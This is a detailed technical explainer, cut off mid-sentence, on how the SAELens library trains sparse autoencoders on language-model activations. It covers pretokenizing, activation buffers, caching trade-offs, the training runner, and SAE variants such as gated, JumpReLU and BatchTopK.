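# How SAELens trains sparse autoencoders: tokenizing, activation buffers, caching and training runners

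## What SAELens trains and how its parts fit together

SAELens is an open-source Python library for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small neural networks that break down a language model's internal activations into parts a person may be able to interpret. Joseph Bloom began the code in early 2024, and Decode Research, which also runs the interpretability website Neuronpedia, now hosts it. Its users mostly work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. They use the library to train SAEs and to load ones that other people have trained.

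### Activations, and why researchers decompose them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, using the tokens before it as context, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use to try out their methods, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. A 128-token passage therefore produces about 1.2 million numbers, even if we keep only one vector per layer and token.

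Those numbers contain whatever the model has computed about the passage, but they aren't labeled. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) calls them "huge arrays of numbers" that are difficult to understand. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Each concept then corresponds to a direction in activation space rather than to one coordinate, and the directions overlap, so a researcher learns little from reading the coordinates one at a time.

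An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions by learning a large set of them and rewriting each activation as a sum of a few. LessWrong's entry *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, which Bloom last edited in April 2024, defines the method as an unsupervised way of decomposing activations into interpretable components. "Unsupervised" means that the SAE is trained only on activations, without a list of concepts to look for. Researchers work out afterwards what each direction stands for, typically by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

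The README of *MATS SAE Training*, the GitHub repository from which SAELens grew, describes an SAE with about 49,000 directions that Bloom trained on layer 10 of GPT-2 small. He found one direction that seemed to track when the model was about to predict a pronoun, and added that a larger SAE trained for longer would probably split it into several more specific ones. So the directions an SAE finds depend on its size and training, and one shouldn't read them as a fixed list of the model's concepts.

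The laboratories that developed SAEs have not settled how much weight to put on them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs as a valuable tool. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the company's interpretability team has put less priority on fundamental SAE research, but it also announces a large new suite of SAEs for other researchers to use.

### The basic equations

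An autoencoder is a network whose training target is its own input. Here the input is an activation x, a vector of length d_in. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes a vector f of length d_sae:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

The second half, the decoder, turns f back into an approximation of the activation:

x′ = W_dec f + b_dec

The entries of f are the SAE's latents, often called "features". Each latent has a row in the matrix W_enc, and that row measures how strongly x points in a particular direction. The vector b_enc shifts each measurement up or down, which sets how strong a match must be for the latent to turn on. ReLU then replaces negative results with zero, so each latent is either off or on with a positive strength.

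Each latent also has a column of W_dec, and this column is its direction. With w_i for the i-th column, the second equation becomes

x′ = b_dec + f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … 

where only the active latents contribute anything. The remaining term, b_dec, is an offset common to all activations. The encoder subtracts it and the decoder puts it back, so that the latents only have to account for how this activation differs from a typical one. In SAELens the subtraction is optional, under the setting `apply_b_dec_to_input`.

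Training adjusts the two matrices and the two offsets until x′ comes close to x, while the language model's weights stay fixed. *GPT2 Small SAEs*, the Hugging Face page for the first SAEs that Bloom released, lists an activation length of 768 and an expansion factor of 32. Each of these SAEs therefore has 24,576 latents and nearly 19 million numbers in each of its two matrices.

Good reconstruction is not useful on its own, however. With twice as many latents as dimensions, an SAE could copy any activation exactly by using one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and another for the negative part. Its directions would then just be the original coordinates. Requiring that only a few latents be active at once rules this out, so Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the method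 as finding "sparse, linear reconstructions". Some types of SAE enforce this sparsity with a penalty during training, others with a fixed quota of active latents.

### L0 and dead latents

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The sample code in the guide to extending SAELens computes it by counting the nonzero entries of f for each activation in a batch, then averaging the counts. The copying SAE above would have an L0 of about 768 on GPT-2 small. By contrast, one sample configuration in SAELens' training documentation, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps 100 of 16,384 latents active, or 0.6%.

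A lower L0 gives a researcher fewer parts to interpret per token, but usually a worse reconstruction. David Chanin, one of the library's maintainers, argues that a badly chosen L0 also makes the autoencoder learn the wrong directions, so the choice is not just a matter of taste. He makes this case in posts on LessWrong and in a workshop paper, *Sparse but Wrong: Incorrect L0 Leads to Incorrect Features in Sparse Autoencoders*.

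A dead latent is one that has stopped activating on any input. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a latent is dead when its value before ReLU is negative for every activation in the data. Small changes to its weights then leave its output at zero, so the reconstruction error provides no training signal to revive it. Dead latents use memory and computation but contribute nothing, so an SAE with 24,576 latents, half of them dead, is effectively half that size.

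SAELens can't check a latent against every possible input, so it uses a window to decide whether the latent is dead. The early README describes this window as the number of forward passes (runs of the SAE on a batch) a latent must go without activating before the code treats it as dead. The current sample code uses a window of 1,000 with batches of 4,096 activations, or about 4.1 million tokens. A latent for something that appears once in ten million tokens could therefore count as dead even if it works correctly. The trainer logs the number of dead latents during training, and a rising count is one of the clearer signs that a run is going badly.

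### Hook points

An SAE is trained on vectors from one place in one model, which the user has to name. SAELens takes its names from TransformerLens, a separate library that loads language models with labelled hook points, where a program can read or change the vectors passing through. Layers are numbered from zero, so `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out` refers to the output of the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in the first layer. `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` refers to the residual stream as it enters layer 8. The residual stream is the running vector for each token, which every layer takes as input and adds its own result to.

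The SAE's input size, d_in, must equal the length of the vectors at the hook point, which is 768 in the residual stream of GPT-2 small and 2,304 in the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The user chooses the number of latents, d_sae. If TransformerLens does not support a model, SAELens can load the version from Hugging Face, the main public repository of models and datasets, but the hook names then follow that version's structure. The output of layer 1 in GPT-2 is `transformer.h.1` in the Hugging Face version and `blocks.1.hook_resid_post` in TransformerLens, so it is easy to use the wrong name when copying settings between runs.

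### From text to a trained SAE

The training documentation includes a small example run that trains an SAE with 16,384 latents on a one-layer model trained on very short stories. The SAE learns from activations at the hook point `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out`, each of which has 1,024 numbers.

The data starts as text, which must be converted into tokens. `PretokenizeRunner` can do this ahead of time and save the tokens in fixed-length sequences, so that later runs don't have to repeat the work. If the user gives SAELens raw text instead, `ActivationsStore` tokenizes it during training. The example downloads a dataset that Apollo Research had already tokenized.

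`ActivationsStore` also feeds the model 16 contexts at a time, each a sequence of 256 tokens that the model reads in one piece. Each pass yields 16 × 256 = 4,096 activations at the hook point. The store mixes these with activations from other contexts in a buffer, then draws shuffled batches of 4,096. It mixes them because activations from neighbouring tokens in a document are too similar to make a good training batch.

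A user who expects to train many SAEs at the same hook point can run `CacheActivationsRunner` first. It computes the activations once and writes them to disk, so later training runs read them instead of running the language model. This step is also optional, and it can take up a lot of disk space.

`LanguageModelSAETrainingRunner` runs the whole job. It takes a single configuration object, loads the language model, sets up the SAE and the activation store, and passes batches to `SAETrainer`, which contains the training loop. Each batch updates the SAE's weights once. The example makes 30,000 updates, using about 123 million activations, and the runner then returns the trained SAE. A first-time user needs to call only this runner. The maintainers estimate that training a decent SAE on a full-sized language model takes a matter of hours on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor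 from 2020.

### From research scripts to version 6

SAELens began as the scripts Bloom used to train 12 SAEs, which were released on 2 February 2024 in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024). Bloom trained the SAEs in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), with Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy as mentors. The scripts were public under the name MATS SAE Training, and Bloom admits in the README to not having planned to share them until others found them useful.

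To revive dead latents in these SAEs, Bloom used "ghost gradients", an extra training term that replaces ReLU with an exponential so that even an inactive latent gets some gradient. Bloom reported in an update that a reader had found a mistake the night after the post went up. The code applied the exponential after ReLU instead of in place of it. ReLU outputs zero for a dead latent, and the exponential of zero is one regardless of the weights, so the encoder weights of dead latents got no gradient. In follow-up tests, Bloom found that the SAEs were still quite good. Version 6 later removed ghost gradients.

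According to the changelog kept by the security service Safety, Chanin turned the scripts into an installable package, `sae_lens`. The release dates in piwheels' *sae-lens* show that version 0.1.0 came out on 6 April 2024, version 1.0.0 three weeks later, and version 5.0.0 on 29 November that year. By convention, a new first digit means that existing code may stop working, so a tutorial from 2024 is an unreliable guide to the library today.

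Version 6.0.0 followed on 14 July 2025, eleven weeks after its first test release. In the SAELens migration guide, the maintainers explain why they made breaking changes again. They wanted simpler configurations, because the number of options had confused and daunted new users. They wanted a separate class for each type of SAE, with only the options that apply to it. They also wanted to separate training an SAE from running a language model, so that people could train SAEs on other networks, such as vision models. Version 6 renamed `SAETrainingRunner` to `LanguageModelSAETrainingRunner`, which distinguishes it from runners of other kinds. The maintainers also simplified the loading of finished SAEs, which they expect to matter to more people than training does.

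In October 2025 the project moved from Bloom's personal GitHub account to Decode Research's. The release notes for version 6.19.0, dated 27 October, record the change of addresses (Decode Research, *Releases*, 2025). Chanin, Hanna and colleagues call SAELens "Decode's library" and name Chanin as its active developer (*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, 2026).

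SAELens has also gained maintainers. In July 2024, PyPI's package page, *SAE Lens*, listed Bloom and Chanin. By December 2025, the README in *SAELens* by Bloom, Tigges and colleagues (2024) had added Curt Tigges and Anthony Duong, and the repository had 58 contributors. SourcePulse's *SAELens*, a summary from February 2026, lists the same four names. The package had reached version 6.43.0 by 1 May 2026, according to the package index DepScope's *sae-lens*. In July 2026, Neuronpedia thanked several new outside contributors to SAELens, and Chanin for keeping up with the fixes and updates.

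## From text to batches of activations: pretokenizing, streaming and caching

The tutorial run consumes about 123 million activations, which SAELens has to generate from text. It can do this while the SAE trains, or the user can do part of it beforehand. `PretokenizeRunner` saves tokens, which take a few bytes each, while `CacheActivationsRunner` saves activations, which take 4,096 bytes each in the tutorial and more in larger models. Saving activations therefore needs more thought than saving tokens.

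### Tokenizing once

According to the SAELens training documentation, tokenization can slow training down. `PretokenizeRunner` avoids this, and it can also upload the tokens to Hugging Face for others to use. Because documents vary in length, the runner joins them end to end and cuts the result into contexts of equal size.

Three settings control the special tokens it adds. `begin_batch_token` goes at the start of every context, `begin_sequence_token` at the start of every document, and `sequence_separator_token` between documents. The sample configuration for GPT-2 uses contexts of 128 tokens, with a beginning token at the start of each context, an end token between documents, and nothing at the start of a document. If the first two documents have 50 and 100 tokens, the first context contains the beginning token, all of the first document, the separator and 76 tokens of the second document.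 The other 24 tokens go into the next context, after a new beginning token.

These settings have to suit the language model. Tokens in the second document can still attend to the first, and the separator is the only sign that the subject has changed. A model trained with a different separator may not treat this one as a break. A model always trained with a beginning token may compute unusual activations without one, and the SAE would then learn from those. The tokenizer must also be the model's own, because the same token number stands for different text in different models. The runner saves a small metadata file with the dataset that records the tokenizer, context size and special-token settings, so later users can check them.

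The documentation lists seven ready-made datasets, for models including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma, with contexts of 128 to 8,192 tokens. Users can train with shorter contexts than the dataset's, but SAELens will give a warning if they do. Longer contexts produce better SAEs, according to the maintainers, but slow training down.

### Filling the buffer

In the mid-2024 source code of SAELens, `ActivationsStore` packs the tokens into contexts and runs the language model on a group of them. It stops the model after the hooked layer because later layers can't change the activation there. For layer 8 of GPT-2 small, this skips the last three of the 12 layers. The current version follows the same scheme. Users once had to give the layer number separately, but SAELens removed that option in version 6 because the hook name already contains the number.

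The store flattens the activations from each pass (16 contexts of 256 tokens in the tutorial) into a single list, without recording which context or position each one came from. Its buffer has room for 64 such passes:

16 × 64 × 256 = 262,144 activations

With 1,024 numbers per activation, each stored in 4 bytes (float32), the buffer takes up 1.07 GB. It would take up 4.3 GB for a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, and shuffling needs extra memory for a temporary copy. The maintainers therefore advise keeping the store in the computer's main memory instead of on the graphics card, an option that appears in Safety's copy of the changelog.

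Once the buffer is full, the store shuffles it, serves half as 32 training batches of 4,096, and keeps the rest. When the batches run out, it makes another 32 model passes, adds the new activations to the retained half, and shuffles again. (The documentation also gives the size of a training batch as `train_batch_size_tokens` times `context_size`, which would be about a million tokens here. The code uses `train_batch_size_tokens` alone.)

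Half the buffer stays behind at each shuffle, so training batches mix activations from several refills. On average, half of a batch comes from the newest refill, a quarter from the one before and an eighth from the one before that. Each activation has a 50% chance of leaving the buffer at each shuffle, so only about 3% remain after five shuffles.

### Why neighbouring tokens make poor batches

Neighbouring tokens usually come from the same document and share its subject and style. The model also computes their activations from almost the same input, since the 201st token in a context draws on the same 200 tokens as the 200th, plus itself. A batch taken straight from 16 contexts would pull the SAE towards the subjects of those texts, and the next batch would pull it towards different ones.

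A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the cost. Take a batch of n activations in which each has m others from its own context, and let ρ be the correlation between activations that share a context. An average over the batch is then about as noisy as an average over

n / (1 + mρ)

independent activations. If ρ is 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration, an unshuffled batch of 4,096 is worth about 155 independent activations, because each has 255 others from its own context. Shuffling the tutorial's buffer reduces m to about four, and the batch is then worth about 2,900.

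The guide to extending SAELens calls consecutive activations "highly correlated" and warns that they can hurt training, but gives no measurement of the effect. It recommends the same buffer for image models, where neighbouring patches cause the same problem.

### Bringing activations to a common scale

Activations also differ in size between models and layers. This matters most for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total strength of the active latents. If every activation and latent doubles in size, the squared reconstruction error quadruples but the penalty only doubles. A penalty setting that works at one layer may therefore be too weak or too strong at another.

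With the option `expected_average_only_in`, SAELens multiplies every activation by a single number:

scaling factor = √d_in / mean norm

The norm of an activation is its length as a vector. Scaling makes the average norm √d_in, which is 32 in the tutorial, so a typical entry has a size of about one. If the mean norm were 128 before scaling, the factor would be 32/128, or 0.25. All activations get the same factor, so their relative lengths don't change. Another option in the 2024 code, `constant_norm_rescale`, gave every activation the same length and scaled the SAE's output back up afterwards.

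In mid-2024, the store estimated the mean norm from 1,000 batches and scaled the activations itself. It applied the scaling factor only to activations newly generated by the language model, so cached ones seem to have reached the SAE unscaled. The trainer now estimates the factor and applies it to all activations, whatever their source. SAELens also began saving the factor in its checkpoints, the snapshots it saves during training. After training, a user can fold the factor into the SAE's weights so that the SAE accepts unscaled activations.

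### Saving activations to disk

`CacheActivationsRunner` makes activations the same way but writes them to disk. The mid-2024 version saved each buffer as a file in safetensors, a simple format for arrays of numbers. The full set was too large to shuffle in memory, so the runner picked two files at random, shuffled their combined contents, and wrote half back to each. By default it did this 20 times after every ten new files and 100 times at the end. At the start of training, the store counted the activations on disk and stopped with an error if there were fewer than the run would use.

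Tom Pollak and Chanin later replaced these files with Hugging Face datasets, a breaking change according to the SAELens changelog. Users can upload the new caches, so one group can run the language model and others can train sparse autoencoders on the cached activations.

The disk space a cache needs is easy to work out. For the tutorial run it is

122.88 million activations × 1,024 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 503 GB

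for a language model whose own weights take up less than 0.1 GB. The 2024 runner could also print an estimate, but its formula left out d_in when the user gave the number format as text, as the default settings did. For this run it would have announced about 0.5 GB. Two-byte numbers would halve the real figure. However, the maintainers report that SAEs often train poorly in bfloat16, a common two-byte format, and they don't know why.

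A training run reads activations from the cache if the user sets `use_cached_activations=True` and gives the cache's location. According to the documentation, options that appear in both the caching and training configurations should have the same values in each, including the model, hook point, dataset, context size and number format. Users can change the number of latents, the type of SAE, the sparsity settings and the learning rate without creating a new cache.

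The changelog mentions a test for mismatched hook names, but the user is still responsible for the other settings. A cache from the wrong dataset could have vectors of the right length, and training would run on it normally. The OSU NLP Group's format for image-model activations guards against this by computing a hash, a short fingerprint, from the model, layers, dataset and other settings. Changing one of these settings changes the hash.

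### Streaming or caching

SAELens can cache activations on disk, but caching is off by default, so a rival library's README is misleading when it lists SAELens among the libraries that cache activations this way. The name of the `streaming=True` setting adds to the confusion, because the setting makes SAELens download the text dataset piece by piece during training and doesn't affect whether activations come from a cache.

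Streaming needs no disk space for activations, and training can start at once. But every new run has to put the text through the language model again. Ten runs of the tutorial with different learning rates would put about 1.2 billion tokens through the model, while caching the activations from the first run would reduce that to 123 million. SAELens could once train SAEs in parallel, but the maintainers removed this feature in 2024 to simplify the code. A cache is now the obvious way to share the language model's work across a sweep of settings.

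How much computation a cache saves depends on the relative sizes of the language model and the SAE. As a rule of thumb, running a network takes two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and training one takes six. The tutorial's language model has 21 million weights, so running it takes about 42 million operations per token, while training its SAE takes about 200 million. Caching would remove only a sixth of the work. Training an SAE with 32,000 latents halfway through Llama-3.1 8B, Meta's model with 8 billion weights, takes about 1.6 billion operations per token, while running the model up to that layer takes about 7 billion. A cache would remove about four fifths of the work from every run after the first.

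So caching helps most with large models, but their caches are also the hardest to store. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights. At 7,168 two-byte numbers per activation, the set takes about 43 TB before compression. Renting storage for smaller sets is affordable. *Training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes* puts the price at about $0.79 per terabyte per day on Amazon's cloud, or 40 cents a day for the tutorial's cache. The training process also has to read the data fast enough, and each update in the tutorial needs 17 MB.

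Streaming is usually better for a single long run, because a cache grows with the length of the run and the user would read it only once. For a sweep at one hook point, caching is better if the disk is large enough.

### Replaying a smaller cache

A cache doesn't necessarily need new activations for every training step. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (ICML 2026), Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov tested how well an SAE trains on a smaller set of activations that it sees repeatedly.

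They trained 96 SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, using four SAE sizes and three run lengths. For each combination, they varied the number of distinct activations from the full length of the run down to 1/128 of it. Each SAE in a comparison therefore had the same amount of training, but some trained only on new activations and others trained on the same ones up to 128 times. They mainly measured explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces, on a million tokens kept out of training.

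Very small sets did badly. In the shortest runs, of 128 million activations, the smallest SAE scored 0.580 when trained on the same one million activations 128 times, and 0.639 when every activation was new. But the scores soon levelled off as the sets grew. The table gives the smallest set that came within 0.005 of the best score in the longest runs, of 1.28 billion activations. Storing every activation for one of those runs would take 10.5 TB (9.54 TiB).

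| Latents | Best explained variance | Distinct activations needed | Times each is used | Disk space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20 million | 64 | 164 GB |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40 million | 32 | 328 GB |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80 million | 16 | 655 GB |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160 million | 8 | 1.3 TB |

The required set doubles in size each time the number of latents doubles. Part of the explanation may be that larger SAEs learn rarer features, which a small set may not contain, and repeating the set can't add them. If a feature appears in a fraction p of activations, and the activations are independent, a set of U activations misses it with probability (1 − p)^U. For a feature that appears once in ten million activations, this probability is about 14% for a set of 20 million and almost zero for a set of 160 million.

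Koriagin and colleagues also fitted a formula for the value of repeated data. If a run uses N activations in total but only U distinct ones, each gets R = N/U − 1 repeats, and the whole set is worth

N_eff = U × [1 + R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

fresh activations. R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and it is smaller for larger SAEs. For 32,000 latents, the fitted constants imply an R* of about 17 (if the formula counts latents in thousands, which fits the reported scores). By that estimate, 40 million activations used 32 times are worth about 600 million fresh ones. That is less than half of 1.28 billion, but by then extra data adds so little that the predicted loss in explained variance is only about 0.006.

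Scores also levelled off at two other layers of Llama, in three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, and with two other types of SAE, but the amount of data needed varied. With 32,000 latents and 640 million training activations, Python code needed 40 million distinct activations and mathematical text needed 80 million. Halving the permitted loss to 0.0025 doubled the number needed for Python.

Explained variance also misses some of what a researcher wants from an SAE. Scores for how well a language model could explain the latents stayed high throughout, but for all three SAE sizes tested, they neared their best only with sets two to four times as large as the table recommends. Feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs, sometimes got worse as the set grew. Each result in the main grid comes from a single training run, so small differences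 may be due to chance.

If the main finding carried over to the tutorial's much smaller model, about 8 million activations would be enough, and the cache would shrink from 503 GB to 33 GB. Computation would fall by less than disk use, because the SAE would still train for just as long. For the Llama SAE with 32,000 latents, the operation counts above imply that replaying 40 million activations would cut the total work by a factor of almost five and the cache size by a factor of 32. The study didn't measure running times.

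The mid-2024 version of SAELens would have rejected such a cache because it required at least as many stored activations as the run would use. The changelog for the Hugging Face version mentions a stop at the end of the dataset, so users should check that their version restarts from the beginning before planning a long run that relies on replay.

### SAEs that need pairs of tokens

Some newer SAEs learn from the relation between neighbouring tokens. Bhalla et al. (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, add a training term that links adjacent tokens, and report that this helps separate meaning from grammar. Such an SAE needs pairs of activations from the same context, but `ActivationsStore` returns single activations in random order.

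In issue 630 on the SAELens repository, the GitHub user xXCoolinXx asked how best to add support for this method. They had written a version of the store that finds pairs before the activations leave their context. This version didn't work with joined documents, and it needed a separate record of which positions held only padding. The issue had no reply as of April 2026. Decode Research added a "Temporal SAE" in version 6.20.0, in October 2025, but it is a different method with a similar name.

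## The training runner and the SAE types it supports

To train an SAE on the batches of activations, the user fills in a `LanguageModelSAERunnerConfig`, passes it to `LanguageModelSAETrainingRunner` and calls `run()`. The main decision is which type of SAE to train. All types reconstruct activations from a few latents, but they differ in how they keep the other latents at zero.

### One configuration object

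The outer part of the configuration applies to any SAE and specifies the language model, hook point, dataset, number of training tokens, batch size and learning rate. Its `sae` field holds a second object with the SAE's size and the options for its type. The tutorial uses a `StandardTrainingSAEConfig` for this object. To train a BatchTopK SAE on the same activations, the user replaces it with a `BatchTopKTrainingSAEConfig` and changes nothing else. A third object, `logger`, controls what SAELens sends to Weights & Biases, a web service that plots training progress.

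In mid-2024, the SAELens source code listed about 80 options on a single level, including four that its comments marked as unused. Some options conflicted with each other, so the code had to reject those combinations. For example, a user couldn't fix the length of the decoder's directions at 1 and also weight the sparsity penalty by that length.

Version 6 removed several training options. According to the SAELens migration guide, some were redundant, such as `expansion_factor`, which only set `d_sae` as a multiple of `d_in`. The maintainers replaced others with a fixed choice. SAELens now always initializes the offset `b_dec` to zero and the decoder with a method Anthropic published in April 2024. Users can no longer fix the length of the decoder's directions, because SAELens always weights the L1 penalty by that length instead. The maintainers also removed ghost gradients, noise injection,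 a rescaled reconstruction error and a separate fine-tuning phase as legacy or rarely used features. They removed `activation_fn` because the SAE type now determines the activation function.

### What happens during a run

Once the runner has loaded the language model and set up the SAE and the activation store, `SAETrainer` repeats one step until it has used all the training tokens. It takes a batch, encodes and decodes it, and computes the loss, which is the squared reconstruction error, averaged over the batch, plus any sparsity penalty. It then updates the weights with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the size of each weight's step to its recent gradients. It also tracks which latents were active so that it can count the dead ones.

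The tutorial's SAE has two matrices of 1,024 × 16,384 numbers. With the offsets, it has about 33.6 million parameters, which take up 134 MB in float32. Adam stores two running averages for each parameter, which take up another 269 MB.

The learning rate stays at 0.00005 for the first 24,000 of the 30,000 steps and falls linearly over the last 6,000. The L1 penalty starts at zero and reaches its full strength after 1,500 steps. The maintainers recommend this warm-up because it helps to avoid dead latents. A strong penalty at the start can switch off latents before they have learned a useful direction. The trainer logs measurements every 30 steps and runs an evaluation every 600. The log includes the reconstruction error, explained variance, sparsity and number of dead latents.

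Like the documentation, the summary that the 2024 code printed before training mistakenly multiplied `train_batch_size_tokens` by the context size. With the tutorial's settings, the summary would have shown a dead-latent window of about a billion tokens instead of 4.1 million.

### Standard SAEs and shrinkage

The standard SAE uses the ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ (f_1‖w_1‖ + f_2‖w_2‖ + …)

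λ is the setting `l1_coefficient`, which is 5 in the tutorial, and ‖w_i‖ is the length of latent i's direction. If the penalty didn't include these lengths, the SAE could halve it by halving every f_i and doubling every w_i, without becoming any sparser.

The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose that an activation contains one feature with strength a, and that the matching latent has a direction of length 1. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at

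f = a − λ/2

With λ = 5, the latent comes out 2.5 too low. A feature of strength 10 gets a value of 7.5, and a feature weaker than 2.5 gets 0. The tutorial's activations have an average length of 32, so this is a substantial error for all but the strongest features. A smaller λ would reduce the error, but more latents would then be active.

### Gated SAEs

The gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, separates the decision to turn a latent on from the estimate of its strength. The encoder computes two numbers for each latent:

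gate_i = (row i of W_enc) · (x − b_dec) + b_gate,i

mag_i = exp(r_i) × (row i of W_enc) · (x − b_dec) + b_mag,i

f_i equals ReLU(mag_i) if gate_i is positive and zero otherwise. Because gate_i and mag_i use the same row of W_enc, the gated version of the tutorial's SAE would have only about 33,000 extra parameters.

The L1 penalty applies to ReLU(gate_i), not to the strengths. The on/off decision is a step function with zero slope, so the reconstruction error can't train the gate. To train it, the loss has a third term, the error of a second reconstruction that uses ReLU(gate_i) as the strengths. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a frozen copy of the decoder for this term, so that the term trains only the encoder. The 2024 SAELens code didn't freeze the decoder, so its gated SAEs differed slightly from the paper's.

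In tests on models with up to 7 billion weights, the gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs to reconstruct activations about as well, without the shrinkage. Human raters found the gated SAEs' latents about as easy to interpret as those of standard SAEs. Each update takes 50% more computation, but total training time grows by less because much of it is spent producing or loading activations.

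### JumpReLU SAEs

A JumpReLU SAE gets a similar effect with less machinery. Write z_i for the encoder's output before the activation function. Each latent has its own learned threshold θ_i:

f_i = z_i if z_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

With plain ReLU, the SAE can suppress weak false matches only by lowering b_enc, which also lowers the latent's value on true matches. A threshold removes the weak matches and leaves the others unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, combined this with a penalty on the number of active latents instead of their strengths:

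loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

SAELens calls this the "step" penalty, and its λ is the setting `l0_coefficient`. The difficulty is that a small change in a threshold usually changes nothing for a given activation, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over all activations does change smoothly, though. Raising θ_i slightly turns latent i off for the activations with z_i just above the threshold. Each of these saves λ in penalty but adds some reconstruction error, so the gradient of the average loss is

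(average added error − λ) × p(θ_i)

where p(θ_i) measures how common values of z_i near the threshold are. Training therefore raises the threshold as long as the latent's weakest activations reduce the error by less than λ each.

To estimate this gradient, the trainer uses only activations with z_i in a small window around the threshold. `jumprelu_bandwidth` sets the window's width. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few activations fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide. SAELens version 6 raised the default bandwidth from 0.001 to 0.05 and the starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01 to make the SAEs respond faster.

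Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues found that JumpReLU SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, reconstructed activations better than gated SAEs with the same L0, and at least as well as TopK SAEs. But the step penalty is hard to use. Chanin reports in *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* that L0 barely falls during the first billion tokens, whatever the penalty, so a run looks broken for most of its length. The maintainers advise training on at least 2 billion tokens, about 16 times as many as the tutorial uses.

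Anthropic's interpretability team described a different recipe in January 2025, and SAELens now offers it as `jumprelu_sparsity_loss_mode="tanh"`. Its penalty is

λ × (tanh(4 f_1‖w_1‖) + tanh(4 f_2‖w_2‖) + …)

Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If w_i has length 1, a latent with strength 0.1 incurs 38% of the full penalty and one with strength 0.5 incurs 96%. For stronger latents, the penalty is practically a count, so it causes little shrinkage, but its slope can still push weak latents towards zero. The step penalty trains only the thresholds, whereas the tanh penalty's gradient reaches all the encoder's weights. SAELens' sample configurations also use a much wider window for tanh (2.0) than for the step penalty (0.01). A small additional penalty on inactive latents, the "pre-act loss", helps prevent dead latents.

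Chanin found that this version responds to the penalty setting much as a standard SAE does and doesn't need a huge number of tokens. It also beat BatchTopK at high L0 in a test on Gemma 2 2B that used 16 latents at a time to detect known concepts. Anthropic's team had not tested most of its choices separately, so it isn't clear which of them matter.

### TopK and BatchTopK SAEs

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent values for each activation and sets the rest to zero. The user therefore chooses L0 directly, and there is no sparsity penalty to shrink the values that remain. Gao and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2024. They also added a loss term to revive dead latents, which *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) summarises. The SAE uses a set of dead latents, usually 512, to reconstruct the error left by the active ones, and the trainer adds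 the error of this second reconstruction to the loss with a weight of about 1/32. This gives the dead latents a gradient that trains them to reconstruct what the active ones miss.

A fixed k gives every token the same number of latents, even though some activations contain more information than others. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda's BatchTopK applies the limit to the whole batch instead. With k = 100 and a batch of 4,096 activations, it keeps the 409,600 largest values in the batch. In their experiments, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. The start-of-text token, which carries little information, used very few.

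After training, this rule would be awkward, because whether a latent is on for one token could depend on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace it with a fixed threshold, the smallest value that survived in each batch, averaged over many batches. This makes the trained model a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every latent. SAELens saves it as one, so the configuration of a loaded BatchTopK SAE lists its type as "JumpReLU". With a fixed threshold, its L0 on new text may differ somewhat from k.

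On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU. On Gemma 2 2B, it again had the lowest reconstruction error, but in two of three settings JumpReLU degraded the language model's predictions less when the reconstructions replaced the real activations. All the SAEs trained on a billion tokens, half of what SAELens' maintainers advise for the step penalty, so the comparison may be unfair to JumpReLU.

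BatchTopK has since become a common choice. For example, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for all its SAEs. Research on plain TopK also continues, and *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds two sparsity terms to TopK SAEs trained on a vision model.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Large SAEs are especially prone to feature absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) describes a latent for female words in a model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, it was active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, a separate latent responded to "Lily" and the general one no longer did. This absorption means one fewer active latent for each "Lily", so training for sparsity favors it, but a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as female.

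A Matryoshka SAE discourages this by reconstructing each activation several times, each time with a longer part of its list of latents. SAELens' sample configuration sets `matryoshka_widths` to 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, so the loss is

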